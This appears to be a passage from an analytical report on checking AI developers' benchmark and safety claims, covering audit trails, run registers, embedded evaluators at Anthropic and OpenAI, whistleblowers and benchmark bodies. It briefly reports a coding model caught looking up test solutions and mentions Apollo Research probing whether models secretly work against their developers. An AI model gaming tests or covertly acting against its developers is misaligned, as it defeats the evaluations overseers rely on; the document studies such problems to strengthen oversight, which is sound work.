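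Secret questions don't stay secret forever, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to the developer's servers and trusting the developer not to keep them. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes, which can greatly affect rankings. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers corrected a benchmark. The researchers flagged questions that an unusual number of models got wrong, and 84% of those turned out to be faulty. Benchmark owners agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to maintaining their tests.

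### No leaderboard without an audit trail

When critics get a lower score than a developer did, the developer can blame the critics' harness. It loses that excuse if it publishes its own harness and the full transcripts of its model's work. Critics can then repeat the test under the same conditions, or read the transcripts for signs of cheating, which is how outside users caught IQuest-Coder looking up solutions. Customers can also look at the evidence themselves instead of choosing whom to believe.

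In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule for the benchmarks themselves: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score should come with an account of

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which requirements the tests assume but the task descriptions omit;
- what the benchmark's owners did to limit leaks; and
- how much uncertainty remains.

If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the reader should get a separate score for that part. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, but reviewers have doubts about 150 of them. If it solves 74% of the other 350, it must have solved 94% of the doubtful ones, a difference the reader couldn't see from the overall score alone.

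Ganhotra would apply the rule to developers' private benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not explain what the benchmark contained. OpenAI also withdrew its support for two public benchmarks without publishing its verdict on each task, so developers who kept using the benchmarks couldn't remove the faulty tasks.

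Readers can learn a lot about the test from an audit trail, but much less about which results the developer left out. A developer that ran twelve benchmarks could publish flawless documentation for the best four. Transcripts of public runs may also end up in other models' training data and contaminate the next round of scores. The rule works only if readers ignore scores without an audit trail. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already print footnotes about memorised test questions beneath scores they continue to advertise.

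### A register of every run

Selective reporting is easier to detect if a developer must say in advance what it will test. The developer would give an independent registry a list of the benchmarks, model variants and number of attempts, then publish a result for every entry so that readers could see if any were missing. Readers could also correct for luck. If they knew that a score of 63.4% was the best of ten similar variants on 500 tasks, they could work out that a typical variant would score about 60%.

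Medicine offers some evidence that registering trials in advance reduces selective reporting. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers were free to choose which outcome to emphasise, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, only two of 25 did. Other things had also changed, including improvements in ordinary treatment that made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. But the fall from 57% to 8% is so large that a decline in selective reporting probably explains part of it.

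AI developers test their models far more often than doctors run trials. A developer may score hundreds of saved versions during training, and a register of all those scores would be long and nearly useless. A workable rule might cover only the versions the developer considered releasing and the benchmarks it ran on them. But a developer could then run the tests informally first and register only those it expected to do well on.

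A leaderboard can enforce such a rule more easily because it keeps its own record of entries. After finding that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommended that the site limit how many variants a developer can test and stop developers from withdrawing scores. When a developer runs tests on its own computers, only someone inside the company could check the list.

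### METR at Anthropic

In August 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, began working inside Anthropic. Anthropic announced this "employee-like access" in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

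METR (2026) had already done this kind of review in May, when it examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but Anthropic had not established it in its report.

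The August risk report is a better example of something only an insider could catch. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

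Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But it made Anthropic sound surer than it was, so it was at least a mild overstatement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's main report on its time at Anthropic shows the limits of this kind of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR contributed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. One measurement gave 1.9 times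 for Anthropic's own models, but 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

Readers can't easily judge which figure is better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British parliament asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. In a letter, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR’s work" (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

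Redactions don't always matter this much. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic's October terms give it narrower redaction rights than the terms behind METR's November report. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication and can redact only preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report. METR started its work two months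 before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may explain the difference.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups. Apollo Research, which had tested Muse Spark for Meta, will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

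| Assessor | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can redact preset categories but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and researchers | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and staff remarks need confirmation |
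| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some lessons |

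Apollo Research wants to be present while models are trained. Outside groups used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI's rules make it hard to publish what its employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a test was badly designed, Apollo must either find independent evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The public would then know that something was missing, but not what the engineer had said. OpenAI cannot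 remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to describe its own restrictions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right, and in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* it promises to list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the board that oversees OpenAI. The committee can act on a result that customers never see, but such a result does not affect OpenAI's reputation.

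Delaying publication can also soften a finding. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September that give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. But if the problem is a misleading sentence in a model card, a delay leaves it uncorrected while customers are choosing a model.

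Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

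### Can a guest be independent?

None of this access is permanent. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. But both need companies to give them access again. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce can see. An assessor that expects a harsh report to end its access has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody makes a threat.

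Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how much such dependence matters in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and their factories cut their pollution.

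Unlike those auditors, AI assessors don't rely on fees from the companies, and their reputations depend on a small, suspicious community of safety researchers. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and got deeper access in August, so criticism didn't end that relationship. But one case can't show how a developer would react to a finding that threatened a launch or a share sale. An assessor's leniency is also hard to detect when the developer has redacted the evidence.

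Some of the other arrangements raise more familiar conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but one of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

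The Gujarat experiment suggests that developers could improve the system by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body choose which assessor inspects each developer. A developer would then have no say over whether a critical assessor came back.

### Staff who know the result is wrong

Employees already have the access that assessors want. An engineer who sees twelve benchmark results and only four of them in the launch post can expose selective reporting without running any tests. Protecting staff who speak up therefore makes exposure more likely. It also gives managers a personal reason to be cautious, because any colleague might report them.

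Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied how frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of them than either the Securities and Exchange Commission or the companies' auditors did. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that money encourages employees to report fraud and that protection from dismissal is not enough. An engineer at an AI developer may have millions of dollars in company shares and no prospect of a reward for reporting overstated results.

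OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. Its policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, including California's attorney general. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called it the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company. AIWI and more than 35 co-signatories want the other developers to publish their policies.

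Whistleblower protections are better suited to reports of lawbreaking than to reports of exaggerated results. California's SB 53, for example, would not protect an engineer who objected to an overstated coding score. Anonymity also offers little protection when only five people have seen the unpublished results. The people who receive a report usually work for the same company as the whistleblower.

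### Benchmark bodies that punish their members

Computer makers exaggerated test results long before AI companies did, and some of them set up organisations to stop it. Hardware and database companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to measure how fast systems handle business transactions. A TPC-certified auditor must check a result before a company can publish it. The company must also publish a full report of the hardware, software settings and price, and competitors can challenge that report.

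In 1993, critics accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to raise its TPC score. Oracle replied that the rules did not forbid this, much as Chatbot Arena's rules did not clearly forbid Meta's experimental model. The TPC then banned such "benchmark specials". In 2009, it fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising that a new system was faster than IBM's before Oracle had an audited result, and made it stop the advertisement. Oracle could easily afford the fine, but that October it published an audited result that beat IBM's.

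The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) runs widely used tests of processors. In 2024, it declared more than 2,600 published results non-compliant because an Intel compiler (software that turns code into machine instructions) was built using advance knowledge of one of the tests. Computer makers had submitted many of the results, so they shared the embarrassment for what Intel had done. By then, buyers had presumably been comparing some of the scores for a year or more.

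Makers of phone benchmarks can also remove a product from their rankings. Futuremark did this to several Samsung and HTC phones in 2013. In 2018, its successor, UL, tested Huawei phones with a private copy of its graphics test. The phones recognised the public version by name and ran faster, scoring up to 47% higher than on the otherwise identical private copy. UL removed several models. Even so, some phones continued to give benchmarks special treatment. In 2022, another benchmark company, Primate Labs, removed four generations of Samsung phones because they slowed down ordinary apps but not its test.

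MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models, relies on competitors to check each other. Companies submit their scores with the code and logs behind them, and all entrants can inspect these before anything becomes public. To keep the comparison fair, everyone in the main division must run an equivalent model. A company can enter a system not yet on sale, but must label it a preview and later show that the product performs as promised. Under a similar rule, Meta could have advertised Muse Spark 1.3's "max" setting only as a preview.

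These bodies repair a part of the argument that better testing leaves alone. A withdrawn result costs the company something even if no customer reacts. They can impose that cost for several reasons:

- They control the name of the test, so a company that breaks the rules may lose the right to advertise a score.
- They collect the evidence before publication, while the company still wants something from them.
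- The main competitors all take part, so an absence is conspicuous.
- No single member pays for the whole organisation.

AI leaderboards have little of this power. Anyone can run a public benchmark and publish the score without permission, whereas entrants to the ImageNet challenge needed the organisers' server. ARC Prize could not stop OpenAI from advertising a score for GPT-6 Astra that depended on an unusually powerful harness. A leaderboard that excluded OpenAI would probably be hurt more than OpenAI, because readers want to see the best models ranked, and OpenAI could choose from hundreds of other benchmarks for its next launch.

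Financial ties to developers further weaken some leaderboards as a check on overstated results. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and the company behind Chatbot Arena sells evaluation services to developers it ranks. Neither fact proves favouritism, but an operator will find it harder to punish a large customer.

Developers could create a stronger body together, as the computer makers did. MLCommons, the association that runs MLPerf, already publishes the safety benchmark AILuminate. Honest developers would gain most from such a body, because customers currently discount their scores along with everyone else's. But a developer that expects to score highest on tests it chooses itself has good reason not to join, and the body would be weak without the leading developers.

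### One launch claim, checked seven ways

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "solves 72% of a 500-task coding benchmark, ahead of our closest rival at 69%", and that "testing found no serious cyberattack capability". Behind the announcement are some facts that readers can't see:

- The developer tested ten equally good variants and published the best score, which gained it about three points by luck.
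- It gave its model a longer time limit than the rival had, which added another three.
- The training data contained 28 of the tasks, which added about two.
- It ran twelve benchmarks and published four.
- Its model solved eight of 20 hacking exercises, just below the ten that would have counted as dangerous, but the testers had used poor tools and said so in a memo.

Without the luck, the extra time and the leaked tasks, the model would score about 64%.

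| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test on launch day | A score of about 66% under standard conditions | The leaked tasks |
| 500 new tasks | Possibly nothing, because the leak adds only two points | The other benchmarks |
| Harness, transcripts and leakage check | The longer time limit and the 28 leaked tasks | The ten variants |
| Register of runs | The ten variants and eight missing benchmarks | The leaked tasks |
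| Embedded assessor | The poor tools in the hacking tests | Anything outside its agreed scope |
| Protected employee | The memo, and potentially everything else | Whatever nobody dares to report |
| Benchmark body with sanctions | The unequal comparison with the rival | Tests that it does not control |

The outside test would find a statistically significant gap about 80% of the time. The developer would reply that the tester had used a different time limit, and it would be partly right. If the developer had published its harness, a critic could repeat the test with the longer limit and get about 69%. The remaining three-point gap is within the margin of error, so the critic could learn only from the register that it came from picking the best of ten.

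Testing on new tasks is a surprisingly weak way to detect a small leak. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, a tester would need nearly 9,000 new tasks and as many old ones. Searching the training data for the old tasks works much better. If the search finds the 28 leaked tasks, and the model solved all of them but only about 70% of the rest, luck is very unlikely to be the explanation, because it would produce a perfect score on those 28 about once in 20,000 attempts.

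Checking the safety claim depends almost entirely on people inside the company. An embedded assessor could read the memo and report publicly that the hacking tests did not support the announcement. The developer might redact the scores and the description of the tools, so customers would have to decide whether to trust the assessor without seeing that evidence. An employee could take the memo to the attorney general, who could demand the rest of the evidence.

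Before the launch, a benchmark body would have required both companies to use the same time limit, and its reviewers would have seen the developer's logs while there was still time to change the announcement. The developer could have refused and published its 72% anyway, but without the body's name on it. Even then, the rival's 69% would have needed the same checks before a customer could conclude that the rival had the better model.
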